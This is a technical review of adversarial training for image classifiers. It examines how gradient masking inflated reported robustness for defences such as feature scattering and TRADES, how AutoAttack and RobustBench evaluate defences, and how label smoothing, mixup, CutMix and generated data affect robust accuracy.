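The defences do provide some robustness. An ordinary network on RobustBench classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly but none under AutoAttack, whereas a network trained with feature scattering still classifies 36.64% correctly under the same attack. Smoothed labels alone can't explain the difference, because the heavily smoothed network that Fu and colleagues trained without perturbed images fell to 0.15% accuracy under a strong attack. Training on perturbed images must account for most of the remaining robustness.

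The newer networks' other real advantage is clean accuracy. They are more accurate on clean images than networks from standard adversarial training, but less accurate under attack. These differences are in percentage points, and the last column gives the share of correctly classified clean images that are still classified correctly under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Share that survives |
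|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | baseline | baseline | 51% |
| Feature scattering | +2.8 | −7.4 | 41% |
| Adversarial interpolation | +3.1 | −7.6 | 40% |
| Sensible adversarial training | +4.4 | −9.8 | 37% |
| Bilateral, R-MOSA-LA-4 | +5.7 | −14.7 | 32% |
| Bilateral, R-MC-LA-4 | +5.7 | −17.1 | 29% |

The standard network is a WRN-34-10 and feature scattering uses the slightly smaller WRN-28-10, but this difference probably doesn't explain the gap in robustness. Zhang and Wang trained a standard WRN-28-10 for their own comparison, and it had 44.8% accuracy under PGD-100. AutoAttack would have to lower that by more than 8 points to bring it below feature scattering. But on the standard network that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy was less than a point lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step cross-entropy PGD.

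Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a share $q$ of all images is under attack, feature scattering has the higher overall accuracy when

$$2.84\,(1-q) > 7.40\,q,$$

which means when $q$ is below about 28%. For someone who expects few attacks, it could be the better of the two networks. But adversarial training is normally meant for the case where an attacker can perturb any image, and there the standard network is ahead.

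Models today can reach high clean accuracy without giving up this much robustness. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, a 2024 entry on RobustBench, has 92.16% clean accuracy and 67.73% accuracy under AutoAttack. It uses the same WRN-28-10 architecture as feature scattering, though its training also used 20 million synthetic images.

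## Which warning signs were visible in the original results?

Readers had reason to doubt the feature scattering figures before AutoAttack existed. In the public reviews of Zhang and Wang's paper, which NeurIPS accepted in 2019, all three reviewers found something odd in the CIFAR-10 results.

### The reviewers' doubts

Reviewer 1 pointed to the 8-point gap between accuracy under cross-entropy PGD-100 and under margin-loss PGD-100, since the two figures are close after 100 steps on typical robust networks. Reviewer 2 noticed that accuracy fell as the number of steps rose and that no attack ran for more than 100 steps, so the attacks might have been too weak. Reviewer 3 had never seen label smoothing as strong as 0.5 in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and asked for results with little or no smoothing and for a standard network with the same smoothing.

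All three reviewers objected to the black-box results. Zhang and Wang had made adversarial examples on an undefended network and tried them on their own network. According to the submitted paper, these examples reduced its accuracy to 59.7%, slightly lower than under the strongest white-box attack. That shouldn't happen, because a white-box attacker could use the same examples. Reviewer 1 contrasted this with the 86% that Mądry and colleagues reported for their own network under a transferred attack.

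Zhang and Wang replied that they had entered the wrong figures, which came from a white-box evaluation. Zhang and Wang give these accuracies in the final paper, in percent:

| Examples made on | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Margin-loss PGD-20 | Margin-loss PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An undefended network | 89.0 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 88.8 |
| A second feature scattering network | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 79.8 |

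Accuracy on clean images is 90.0%, so the examples from the undefended network had almost no effect.

Reviewer 1 raised the score from 5 to 7, largely because of this correction, but was uneasy that the authors had missed such an obvious error. Reviewer 2 moved from leaning towards rejection to acceptance. Reviewer 3 had liked the paper from the start and thought the existing score was fair if the authors released their code.

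The reply included an attack that doesn't use gradients, but Reviewer 2 thought it was weak and recommended stronger ones. Reviewer 3 objected that Zhang and Wang had taken the worst of five complete runs instead of the worst result for each image across the runs. This reviewer also wanted the trained network released before the conference, and offered to test it privately if the authors preferred. The conference's summary of the decision repeated the requests for more gradient-free attacks, corrected restarts and a public model.

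Zhang and Wang (2019), in *FeatureScatter*, did release a trained network, but the black-box section of the final paper still covers only transferred examples.

The correction explained the most alarming result, but not the gap between the losses, the falling accuracy or the heavy smoothing. On their project page, Zhang and Wang conclude that the black-box and white-box results together rule out gradient masking as the source of the improvement. The corrected figures don't support that conclusion, because they show that examples from two particular networks transfer poorly, which could happen with or without masking.

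### The signs as diagnostic checks

Anyone can turn the reviewers' doubts into checks on a new defence. The first four comparisons below need only figures from 2019, and the last three use later measurements by Croce and Hein. All figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent.

| Comparison | Feature scattering | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-100: cross-entropy, then margin loss | 68.6, 60.6 | 44.8, 45.4 |
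| Cross-entropy PGD: 20 steps, then 100 | 70.5, 68.6 | 44.9, 44.8 |
| PGD-100: trained without smoothing, then with 0.5 | 35.3, 68.4 | 44.8, 46.1 |
| Strongest white-box PGD, then examples from an undefended network | 60.6, 88.7 | 45.8, 86 |
| Cross-entropy PGD: steps of 2/255, then 16/255 | 66.8, 57.3 | 44.8, 46.5 |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy: one run, then five | 64.4, 62.0 | 44.8, 44.6 |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, then Square Attack | 64.42, 59.12 | 44.75, 53.10 |

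Feature scattering looks suspicious in every row except the one for transferred examples, although the effects of more steps and more runs are small. Standard adversarial training shows no warning signs in any row.

If accuracy differs greatly between attacks using cross-entropy and the margin loss, at least one of the two losses is misdirecting the attack. This check can be tested more widely on the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein attacked under the 8/255 limit. For the sixteen networks whose accuracy under AutoAttack fell only slightly below the reported figure, switching between the two losses changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points, with steps of 2/255. For seven of the nine with large falls, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered accuracy by more than 2 points. Cross-entropy PGD had already brought the other two well below their reported figures.

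However, the gap between accuracy under the cross-entropy and margin losses is a poor guide to how far the reported robustness was overestimated. For sensible adversarial training, the gap is only 2.3 points, but the reported accuracy fell by 23 points under stronger attacks. The margin loss can fail almost as badly as cross-entropy, in which case both give similar accuracies that are far too high.

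If accuracy is still falling at the largest number of attack steps tested, the attack hasn't converged. This sign was much clearer on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, going from 20 to 100 steps lowered feature scattering's accuracy by 11 points and the standard network's by only 2. Accuracy that levels off is less informative. On CIFAR-10, even the 1,000-step attacks in Zhang and Wang's reply left accuracy 22 points above AutoAttack's result.

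**Changing the step size.** This check takes no more computation than an ordinary PGD run and singles out the defences discussed here especially well. Raising the step size from 2/255 to 16/255 made cross-entropy PGD weaker on fifteen of the sixteen networks with small falls, and only 0.2 points stronger on the other. It made the attack 5 to 10 points stronger on feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial training and both bilateral networks. The check missed two networks trained with a replacement for the usual cross-entropy loss, which the change-of-loss check caught, so neither check is enough alone. Both thresholds were chosen after seeing the results, so they may separate new defences less cleanly.

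Repeating the attack and counting each image's worst result shows whether random starts reach different adversarial examples. This method would have corrected the five-run figures in Zhang and Wang's reply, but probably not by much, since even Ma and colleagues' 100 restarts left feature scattering with about 64% accuracy.

A 33-point gain from label smoothing is suspicious, though it doesn't prove gradient masking. Reviewer 1 asked why Zhang and Wang hadn't chosen a smoothing strength of 0.8, which gave about 65% accuracy under their strongest attack instead of 60%. But tuning the strength against PGD may only make the network's errors harder for the attack to find.

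### Black-box attacks and a weak control

Transferred examples that fool a network are evidence that it isn't robust. They would have exposed the network that Fu and colleagues trained with heavy label smoothing and no perturbed images, which classified only 8% of them correctly. If the examples fail, the reason may be the source network. Examples from an undefended network are weak against most adversarially trained ones. A second feature scattering network isn't an ideal source either, because PGD has the same difficulty finding adversarial examples on it. Examples from a robust network without gradient masking would have been a harder test.

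Gradient-free attacks do not require choosing a source. The last row of the table shows that Square Attack, published the year after the review, was stronger against feature scattering than one run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. The white-box attack had therefore been following misleading gradients.

Among Croce and Hein's 25 networks, Square Attack beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on five of the nine with large falls and on none of the other sixteen. Such a win is therefore a good warning sign, but its absence proves little. Square Attack did not beat Auto-PGD on sensible adversarial training or on the bilateral network R-MOSA-LA-4, whose accuracy was 59.09% under Auto-PGD, 64.22% under Square Attack and 29.35% under AutoAttack. The outcome also depends on which white-box attack is used in the comparison. On feature scattering, margin-loss PGD with steps of 2/255 left 55.30% accuracy, already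 below Square Attack's 59.12%, so comparing those two attacks would have given no warning.

Zhang and Wang's own ablation contains another clue, which the reviewers didn't mention. One of their networks trained on images with random noise and no attack at all, with every other setting unchanged, including the smoothing. Nobody would expect much robustness from it, so it can act as a control for the evaluation. These are its accuracies in percent, next to those of an ordinary network:

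| Attack | Random noise with smoothing | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 75.7 | 36.9 |
| PGD-20 | 29.9 | 0.0 |
| PGD-100 | 18.3 | 0.0 |

The network's 75.7% accuracy under FGSM is 21 points higher than that of standard adversarial training in the same paper. Its accuracy drop from 29.9% to 18.3% with more steps shows that PGD-20 was missing many adversarial examples. The noise may have made the network slightly more robust in reality, but such high scores for a control are a reason to distrust the same attacks on the full method.

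### The same mistake with TRADES

Masking can also appear in TRADES, a method most researchers consider reliable. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. Some runs were normal, but others had far higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack.

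Their default was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with the usual limit of 8/255, a ten-step training attack, batches of 256 images and a weight of 3 on the robustness term (the factor $1/\lambda$ in the TRADES loss). They chose the version of each network with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images, then ran AutoAttack on test images. These are two of the runs, in percent:

| Attack | Normal run | Unstable run |
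|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 53.63 | 55.93 |
| PGD-10 | 24.41 | 28.72 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 23.93 | 19.24 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 21.28 | 18.85 |
| FAB | 21.67 | 19.20 |
| Square Attack | 24.26 | 12.15 |
| AutoAttack | 20.27 | 10.42 |

The unstable run has higher accuracy than the normal run on both clean images and images perturbed by PGD-10, but about half its robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Choosing the version with the highest PGD accuracy makes overestimating robustness more likely, because this tends to select networks whose gradients make PGD less effective.

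To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. They trained ten networks for each of several settings on CIFAR-100. With a learning rate of 0.1, these are the numbers of unstable runs out of ten:

| Weight on the robustness term | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
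| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training was more stable at a lower learning rate. With a weight of 3 and batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05, but none were at 0.01. Stability also differed by dataset. With the same weight and batches of 256, all three runs on Tiny ImageNet were unstable, but none of the six on CIFAR-10 were.

Lowering the learning rate during training, as most researchers do, didn't remove the problem at a weight of 1. All three such runs were unstable, and they averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack. With a weight of 6, the averages were 29.4% and 24.4%. A researcher with only the PGD figures would probably prefer the weight of 1, because its clean accuracy is 7 points higher and it seems to lose almost no robustness.

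Li and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't fully trust plain TRADES as a baseline for tasks with many classes. That seems too broad for the usual weight of 6, at which only one of the thirty CIFAR-100 runs in the table was unstable and the released CIFAR-10 network lost only about 3 points under AutoAttack. But the results show that robustness can be greatly overestimated even without smoothed labels or one-step training, and that testing one network doesn't guarantee the same result for another trained with the same method.

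Their explanation is that the network can learn to defeat the attack TRADES trains with, without becoming robust. In some unstable epochs, the network classified perturbed training images more accurately than clean ones, which resembles label leaking.

Li and colleagues track the problem with the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, which measures how much further the attack could raise the loss if the loss were linear around its final image. For an attack that moves from $x$ to $x^k$, it is

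$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x^k)\|_1 - (x^k-x)\cdot\nabla_x L(x^k).$$

Suppose two colour values have gradients of 0.3 and −0.2, and the attack can change each by at most 8. If it raises the first by 8 and lowers the second by 8, FOSC is $8\times0.5-(2.4+1.6)=0$, and no further first-order gain is possible. If it raises both by 8, FOSC is $4-(2.4-1.6)=3.2$, because the attack moved the second value the wrong way.

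In the unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply in the same epoch that the loss surface became jagged, while PGD accuracy barely changed. When FOSC passed a threshold, Li and colleagues added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which brought the network out of the unstable state. With the same seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, and accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 27.6% to 24.5%.

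FOSC can show that an attack hasn't converged, but it can't detect masking that makes the attack converge in the wrong place. In the one-dimensional example of imbalanced gradients above, PGD stops at the right-hand edge with the loss still rising to the right. FOSC is zero there, although the adversarial example is at the opposite edge.

### AutoAttack's own limits

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. Its settings are fixed, so researchers can compare results and can't weaken the attack by choosing poor settings. But the attack can't adapt to an unusual defence, and anyone can tune a defence against the public code.

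The clearest failure is the defence with an abrupt activation function, which kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack's result was still much closer to that figure than the 52.4% reported in the defence's own paper.

Because of this case, AutoAttack's developers added a warning that appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the three gradient-based attacks achieve together. Li and colleagues' unstable run would very probably trigger it, since Square Attack lowered accuracy much further there than any of the other three did. The run's 10.42% accuracy under AutoAttack may therefore still be too high.

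The warning is about the reliability of AutoAttack, not of a defence's original evaluation. On feature scattering, the targeted DLR attack alone is far stronger than Square Attack, so a network's reported robustness can be badly inflated without triggering the warning.

### How RobustBench handles doubtful cases

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, but only for networks on which Croce and colleagues expect it to work. It excludes three kinds of defence:

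- networks whose gradients with respect to the image are generally zero, for example because they round the colour values first
- networks that use randomness when they classify an image
- networks that solve an optimization problem for each image they classify

Such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness, and evaluating them usually requires an attack designed for the specific defence. The restrictions may exclude a useful idea, but Croce and colleagues accept this to get reliable figures. They also require a public paper and access to the trained network, and they run the standard test themselves. They may temporarily list a network based on its developers' own AutoAttack result, but they mark it as unverified.

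Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed network. RobustBench gives the AutoAttack result and the best known robust accuracy in separate columns, and ranks networks by the latter. The extra attacks usually change little. Adding the MultiTargeted attack lowers most of the affected entries by less than 0.1 points. These three CIFAR-10 entries fell further, with accuracies in percent:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the figure |
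|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28 | 73.10 | Auto-PGD with substitute gradients |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08 | 68.94 | Auto-PGD with substitute gradients |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28 | 64.20 | Examples made on the network it builds on |

MeanSparse, from 2024, adds an operation to an already trained network. The successful attack was adapted to replace that operation's gradient with a more useful approximation. The larger MeanSparse network would lead the table under AutoAttack alone, but the adapted attack puts it second. RobustBench doesn't mark either MeanSparse entry as potentially unreliable.

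The stable neural ODE does have the mark. It would rank fifth by AutoAttack accuracy alone but ranks 16th by best known accuracy. The attacker used Auto-PGD to make adversarial examples on the original network, without the added component, then tested the complete defence on them. Transferred examples were a weak test of feature scattering, but they worked here because the source network was so closely related to the target.

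For older entries, including feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, RobustBench lists the reliability of the AutoAttack result as unknown.

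## Do label smoothing and mixup still help adversarial training under reliable evaluation?

AutoAttack showed that several published robustness figures were far too high. This doesn't show that label smoothing or mixup is useless, because the released networks differ from the baselines in many other ways. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that ranking methods by their released networks may even underrate a good method trained with poor settings.

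Weight decay, which pulls all of a network's weights slightly towards zero at every update, is Pang and colleagues' main example. They used standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to train several WRN-34-10s that differed only in weight decay. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.43% with a weight decay of 0.0001, 48.72% with 0.0002 and 52.19% with 0.0005. Zhang and Wang used 0.0002 for feature scattering, as did Lee and colleagues for AVmixup. Raising it to 0.0005, a change unrelated to either defence, added about 3.5 points in Pang and colleagues' standard networks.

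To judge an ingredient, researchers therefore need networks that differ only in that ingredient, and an attack strong enough to get past gradient masking.

### Light label smoothing gives a small gain

Pang and colleagues made this comparison for label smoothing. They kept the better weight decay, trained for 110 epochs and used the version of each network with the highest accuracy under PGD-10. These are the accuracies in percent:

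| Smoothing strength | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD-10 | 53.58 | 54.04 | 54.22 | 54.34 | 54.13 |
| ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 48.51 | 48.76 | 49.20 | 49.24 | 48.83 |
| WRN-34-10, PGD-10 | 56.60 | 56.88 | 57.31 | 57.55 | 57.63 |
| WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | 52.19 | 52.74 | 53.00 | 52.70 | 52.71 |

The largest gain under AutoAttack is 0.7 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.8 on the WRN-34-10, and clean accuracy barely changes. These gains are small but probably real, because when Pang and colleagues trained a TRADES network of the same size with five random seeds, its accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of only 0.10 points.

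On the WRN-34-10, accuracy under PGD-10 is highest at a smoothing strength of 0.4, but accuracy under AutoAttack is highest at 0.2. Someone who tuned the strength against PGD would therefore smooth too much. The choice of attack also matters on the ResNet-18. With 1,000 steps and ten restarts, smoothing at a strength of 0.4 raises accuracy by 0.65 points if the attack maximizes cross-entropy, but lowers it by 0.11 points if the attack maximizes the margin loss.

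These distortions are much smaller than those in Ma and colleagues' test, where a smoothing strength of 0.5 widened the gap between PGD and a stronger attack by 6 points. In the table above, raising the strength from 0 to 0.4 widens the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack by only half a point on the WRN-34-10. The two groups used different attacks and training settings, so their results don't show at what strength masking begins. But heavy smoothing didn't give a larger real gain than light smoothing in either test.

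Label smoothing also helps less when other settings are already good. Pang and colleagues trained a larger network, a WRN-34-20, with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.64% without label smoothing, 53.66% with a smoothing strength of 0.1 and 53.39% with 0.2.

Light smoothing seems harmless even in one-step training, where Naseer and colleagues found that heavy smoothing caused the most masking. When Pang and colleagues tested *Fast is better than free*, label smoothing of 0.1 raised accuracy by 0.28 points under PGD-10 and by 0.44 points under AutoAttack. If smoothing had mainly made PGD less effective, accuracy should have risen more under PGD-10 than under AutoAttack.

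Pang and colleagues suggest that label smoothing helps by correcting the network's confidence. An adversarially trained network classifies only 80% to 85% of clean images correctly, so training it to be certain of every label makes it more confident than it should be. They recommend a smoothing strength of 0.1 to 0.2 and careful evaluation because of the risk of gradient masking.

Their tests also cover a method related to sensible adversarial training, which stops the training attack early for some images. On the WRN-34-10, three versions of this rule raised clean accuracy by 2.2 to 2.7 points and lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.8 points, about as much as clean accuracy rose, so the trade-off was worse than the PGD-10 results suggested.

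### Robust overfitting

Mixup is usually used to reduce overfitting, which is a serious problem in adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images rises briefly after the first drop in the learning rate and then declines, while the network continues to improve on perturbed training images, a pattern they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

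The decline that Lee and colleagues saw in their standard network halfway through training is probably robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues still found robust overfitting when they lowered the learning rate smoothly, though robust accuracy peaked at a lower level.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that does best on images held out from training. TRADES had already benefited from something similar, since its released code stops training one epoch after the learning rate drops. When Rice and colleagues continued training TRADES to the end, its accuracy under PGD fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Standard adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the 20-step attack used in the TRADES paper, compared with the 56.6% reported there for TRADES.

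Much of TRADES's apparent advantage over standard adversarial training therefore came from when training stopped. This also holds under AutoAttack, where RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 53.42% for Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network and 53.08% for TRADES, although the early-stopped network is larger.

Rice and colleagues then tested whether mixup could do better than early stopping. They also tested cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image. All the networks were small ResNet-18s with standard adversarial training, and the accuracies under PGD-10 are in percent:

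| Training | Best version | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 53.3 | not applicable |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Additional unlabelled images | 59.8 | 52.9 |

With early stopping alone, the version selected using 1,000 held-out images scores 53.1% under PGD, almost as good as the best one. Mixup and cutout both do worse than that if training runs to the end. Adding mixup to early stopping gains less than half a point, and adding cutout gains nothing. Only the additional images bring a clear gain. These PGD scores don't establish how much mixup helps under stronger attacks, but PGD usually overestimates a defence's robustness, and even so the gain from mixup was almost zero.

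Soft labels might also limit robust overfitting, since they push the network less toward certainty about individual training images. Pang and colleagues' results provide little evidence on this, because they measured each network near its peak rather than at the end of training.

Distillation also softens labels, by training a network on the output probabilities of another network. On RobustBench, a WRN-34-10 trained with low-temperature distillation has 56.94% accuracy under AutoAttack. It ranks fifth among networks of this architecture trained without additional or synthetic images, just over one percentage point behind the first. The leaderboard has no matching network trained on ordinary labels, so it is unclear how much the soft labels contribute.

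### Mixup with weight averaging

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, reopened the question by combining data augmentation with weight averaging. Alongside the current weights $\theta$, the training program keeps a running average $\theta'$ and updates it at every step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

The final network uses the averaged weights. Rebuffi and colleagues used $\tau = 0.999$, so the average covers roughly the last thousand updates, or about ten epochs at their batch size.

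They suspected that averaging works best when the network keeps changing during those epochs without getting worse. If robust overfitting has begun, the average includes less robust versions of the network. Mixup keeps accuracy steady after the learning rate drops, though at a lower level, so averaging should help more.

To test this, they trained WRN-28-10s with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and compared several augmentations. One was CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and divides the label between the two classes by area. All the networks also trained on randomly shifted crops, the usual practice on CIFAR-10. These are the robust accuracies with weight averaging, in percent:

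| Augmentation | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Crops only | 54.44 | baseline |
| Crops and mixup | 55.35 | +0.91 |
| Crops and CutMix | 57.50 | +3.06 |

The attack was strong. It ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and DLR losses, using five restarts of 100 steps for each, and then MultiTargeted with ten restarts of 200 steps. It had no gradient-free component, but that seems to have mattered little, since another CIFAR-10 network from the same group had 64.20% accuracy under the group's own attack and 64.25% under the full AutoAttack.

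Mixup helps adversarial training by about a point, but only with averaging. Without averaging, the best version of the mixup network was clearly worse than the best version of the network trained on crops alone. This explains why Rice and colleagues and two other groups had found no benefit from augmentation.

CutMix depends on averaging just as much. Rebuffi and colleagues averaged the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks and measured 56.35% robust accuracy, 3.8 points more than one of them had alone. A single CutMix network therefore had about 52.5%, roughly one point below the 53.66% for crops alone without averaging, while the averaged pair was almost three points above it.

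They attribute this to differences among the versions being averaged. Three snapshots from one CutMix training run had about the same robust accuracy but failed on different images. Of 10,000 images, each snapshot failed on an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly. When networks make different mistakes, averaging their predictions corrects some of those mistakes. Adversarially trained networks tend to be close to linear within a small region, so averaging the weights of nearby versions should have much the same effect as averaging their predictions.

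CutMix also helped on other networks and datasets. It added about 3 points or more on four wide residual networks and 1.8 on a ResNet-18, although the ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell by 2.6. The gain was 1.75 points for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and 2.0 on Tiny ImageNet, but only 0.5 on SVHN. SVHN images often contain several digits, so a pasted patch may add another and make it unclear which one the network should recognize.

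### Why cutting and pasting beats blending

Mixup and CutMix both blend labels, so soft labels alone can't explain the 2-point difference between them. Cutout also did better than mixup with averaging, although it doesn't soften the labels. The difference must come mostly from what each method does to the image.

Rebuffi and colleagues think that adversarial training needs low-level features such as edges and textures, and that blending images destroys them. Suppose two neighbouring colour values are 100 and 120 in a frog image, and 200 and 180 at the same place in a truck image. Mixup with a weight of 0.7 on the frog gives 130 and 138, so the difference shrinks from 20 to 8, which is no larger than the change an attacker may make to a single value. CutMix takes both values from the same image, unless the edge of the pasted patch runs between them, so the difference stays at 20.

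The best settings fit this account. With averaging, mixup worked best at $\alpha = 0.2$, where one of the two images has more than 90% of the weight in about two thirds of blends, so most training images are nearly unchanged. Robust accuracy fell steadily as the blending got stronger. CutMix and cutout did best with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, which cover 39% of the image. The network can evidently tolerate large changes as long as they leave local detail intact.

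Rice and colleagues found that an $\alpha$ of 1.4 worked best when they trained mixup networks to the end without averaging. Only about 12% of blends are as lopsided at that value. Strong blending helped there because nothing else limited robust overfitting, but it also made the network fit even the training images less well. Adversarial training is already hard for a network, so a method that makes the images much harder to fit can do more harm than good.

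The explanation remains a hypothesis. As further support, Rebuffi and colleagues report that inverting an image's colours and reducing their number, which also alter low-level features, harm robustness too. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022), however, finds that mixup and CutMix perform similarly and that cutout does poorly. It attributes robustness mainly to the low-frequency content of images (their broad shapes and gradual changes in colour), and neither mixup nor CutMix specifically encourages the network to use that content.

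### What the leading networks use

The leading network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table uses light label smoothing and has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it with a smoothing strength of 0.1, TRADES, weight averaging and ten attack steps per update. They list neither mixup nor CutMix among the training settings.

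Bartoldson and colleagues took most of these settings from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), whose best network reached 70.69%. Wang and colleagues explicitly left out CutMix. They probably used the same label smoothing, since Bartoldson and colleagues list it as part of the approach they followed.

Each of the top ten networks on the leaderboard was trained on at least 20 million generated images or builds on a network that was. The best network that uses no generated or other additional images ranks 38th, with 58.09%.

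The value of CutMix fell as generated images became available. In an earlier version of their study, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, tested both. The next table puts their best results next to the later ones, with robust accuracy in percent:

| Training data | CutMix | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | no | 57.14 |
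| CIFAR-10 only | yes | 60.07 |
| With generated images | no | 63.58 |
| With generated images | yes | 64.20 |
| With 50 million images from a better generator | no | 70.69 |
| With 300 million generated images, larger network | none listed | 73.71 |

CutMix adds 2.9 points without generated images but only 0.6 with them. Augmented images stay close to the training images they come from, whereas a good generator can supply new ones. Wang and colleagues also report that their generated images eliminated robust overfitting, which leaves less for augmentation to prevent.

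The quality of the generator matters as well as the number of images. With one million generated images and the same WRN-28-10 architecture, batch size and training length, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.73%, while Wang and colleagues reached 63.96% even without CutMix. Most of that gain probably comes from the better generator, although Wang and colleagues also labelled the images differently. They specified the class when generating each image, while the earlier method used another network to predict the class afterwards.

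Accuracy rose further with more generated images. Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 reached 65.54% with one million, 67.92% with five million and 70.69% with 50 million. The models given more images were also trained for longer, so the 5-point gain isn't due to the number of images alone.

Architecture makes less difference. *Robust Principles* (2023) reports that changing the network's design improves accuracy under AutoAttack by 1 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its RobustBench entry, also trained with 50 million generated images, reaches 71.07% robust accuracy, only 0.4 points more than Wang and colleagues' best network.

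Bartoldson and colleagues tried to measure the effects of size and data more systematically. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\epsilon}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $F$ is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (0 is best). The other letters are fitted constants, and $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the perturbation limit. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third remains even when both are very large, but better images reduce it.

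The formula has no term for label smoothing because all the networks used the same smoothing strength, so it can't be used to estimate how much smoothing contributes. Pang and colleagues' matched networks suggest that the contribution is well under a percentage point. The rise from 57% to nearly 74% in the table above is about twenty times their biggest gain from smoothing.

Even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation, the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small study, people correctly classified only about 90% of the images AutoAttack had produced against the leading network. Some of these images no longer looked like their original class, even though no colour value had changed by more than 8/255. A network that agreed with people on every image would therefore be marked wrong on about a tenth of them.

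Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. They conclude that further progress requires more efficient training methods, better architectures, and attacks limited to valid images.
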